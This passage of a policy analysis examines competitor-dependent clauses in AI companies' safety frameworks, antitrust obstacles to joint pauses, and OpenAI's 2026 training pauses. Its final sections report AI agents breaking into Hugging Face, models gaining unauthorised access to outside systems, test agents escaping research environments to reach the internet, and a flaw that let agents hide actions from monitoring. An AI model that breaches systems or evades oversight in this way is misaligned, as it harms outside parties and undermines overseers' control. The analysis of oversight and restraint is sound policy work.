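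OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, since doing so would require a public announcement and none has surfaced. The clause also seems to have remained in place through the summer. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra apparently reached it first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's outline of the changes that month did not mention competitors, so it is unclear whether the clause will remain.

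### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised a pause in training if progress outpaced the company's safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, though Anthropic could always revise the policy.

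In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the promise with commitments that depend on the company's competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, a threshold close to what an AI restriction would cover. A model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers.

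| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
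| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic cannot tell | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, which most resembles a race, but its other commitments do not cover it. The company can still pause in that situation, as it made explicit in April, but it has no duty to.

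Anthropic's policy reverses the burden of proof in the specimen clause. Under that clause, the restriction stays unless an official has clear and convincing evidence that the rival has continued development. Anthropic commits to delaying only when it has good evidence either that no competitor is close or that every close competitor can show it has contained the risk. In the first case, the commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company does not say how many months would make a lead "significant", and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. When evidence about a rival is poor, as it usually would be for a Chinese laboratory, the restriction would stay in force under the specimen clause, but Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

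Anthropic's main reason for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. People who raise the hostage objection warn of the same outcome but blame the escape clause for it. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore dropped its promise because of what it expected to happen, whereas the specimen clause would apply only after an actual event.

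GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could bring very costly precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the change, the company determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The assessment left considerable room for judgment, though that doesn't show that the incentive affected the result.

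Both reasons have weaknesses. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Because every laboratory can make this argument, the public can't use it to decide which of them should continue. The new terms also replace one bad incentive with another. Anthropic used to gain from doubting its own model's abilities, and it now gains from believing that a competitor is close behind. If the company had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have written that in 2023.

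Some of the policy's duties apply regardless of what competitors do. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic still promises to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, run systematic alignment assessments, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It will not promise that the resulting models will be safe. A statute could divide duties the same way, with an escape clause that lifts limits on development but not requirements for monitoring or disclosure.

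Company policies also change faster than laws. Anthropic issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between April and July, and the latest, version 3.4 (2026), still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting a separate trust, so nobody outside the company votes on it.

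Google DeepMind and Meta have used looser language to similar effect. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its most serious rating for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue, even without a competitor clause, that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack.

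### Pausing only if others do

According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which are also the main choices in an escape clause.

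Unlike a state with an escape clause, which stops first and resumes if its rival continues, Anthropic continues and would stop if its competitors did. Companies that all wait for one another can keep racing even if each would prefer that they all stop, as in the regime that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that asked every laboratory to pause training for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. He blames the lack of any assurance that others would follow, though some companies may not have wanted to stop.

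### Antitrust limits on agreements to pause

Companies that agreed with each other to stop developing AI might break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, and an agreement to limit output is the standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

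Felstead shows how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a formal commitment, a court could find it illegal without considering its purpose. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk between these two, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Features such as commitments, notification and penalties for defecting would make a pause hold, but they would also prove that an agreement existed.

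A safety defence might also fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, since it falls largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom a friendly federal administration could not stop.

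AI companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is to cooperation on safety. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Amodei proposed that the US government consider an antitrust exemption for such cooperation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, thought none was necessary, and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details. An exemption may be unnecessary for shared safety standards but still needed for an agreement to stop development, which restricts output much more directly. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, warned that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to set the rules for everyone else and protect their lead.

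Felstead notes that a statutory restriction would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An escape clause would bring it back. Once an official lifted the restriction, developers that agreed to keep to the old limit would again be competitors agreeing not to produce. Antitrust law would thus discourage coordination that might keep other companies from resuming research when one does. Congress could reduce this effect by writing a narrow exemption into the clause for agreements to stay within the previous limit under a regulator's supervision. Gomez's objection would carry less weight against such agreements, since Congress would have set the limit, not the companies.

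### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The pauses in 2026 needed no agreement because each company decided alone. Most were at OpenAI, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company took that summer. Several of them affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results.

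| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A limited route reopened fairly quickly; the rest case by case | The Hugging Face breach |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Until each project moved to a safer environment | Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
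| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | To gather more evidence that models behave as intended |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |

Fortune (2026) called the August measures the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company acted when it could not yet rule that level out. This is the nearest thing to a test of the competitor clause, because OpenAI followed a burdensome safety rule despite close competition. Its statement did not mention competitors' safeguards, so there is no way to tell whether the clause's conditions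 discouraged it from seeking a release from the rule or whether it never considered one.

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August pause. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed narrower measures, saying it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

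OpenAI therefore held back while a close competitor carried on, which counts against the claim that no developer will stop alone. The company reported delays to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitored, but it also had business reasons to stop. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have hurt that sale.

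The pauses were also short. The two-week and 11-day halts totaled 25 days, about an eighth of an American lead of six or seven months, and affected only part of one company's work. Each ended when OpenAI judged its own repairs sufficient. Before the October restart, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI closed those routes before resuming training. A restriction on automated AI research might not come with specific repairs to complete, and managers would find it harder to defend a pause with no clear end. Freedman expected the length of company pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

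Outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's security work, even with the company's cooperation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An American official would know much less about a Chinese laboratory that claimed to have stopped development.

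Restraint between states would also face different pressures. OpenAI was repairing its own systems and could restart whenever it chose. A government that restrained its industry for years would be acting on a forecast of danger, perhaps without a recent accident to cite, while opponents could point to its rival's latest progress every few months. OpenAI also did not offer to stay paused if Anthropic stopped, or threaten to resume because Anthropic had not. The 2026 pauses are therefore evidence that a developer will stop briefly to fix a fault it can see, but they do not show whether a promise or threat about resuming would change a competitor's behaviour.
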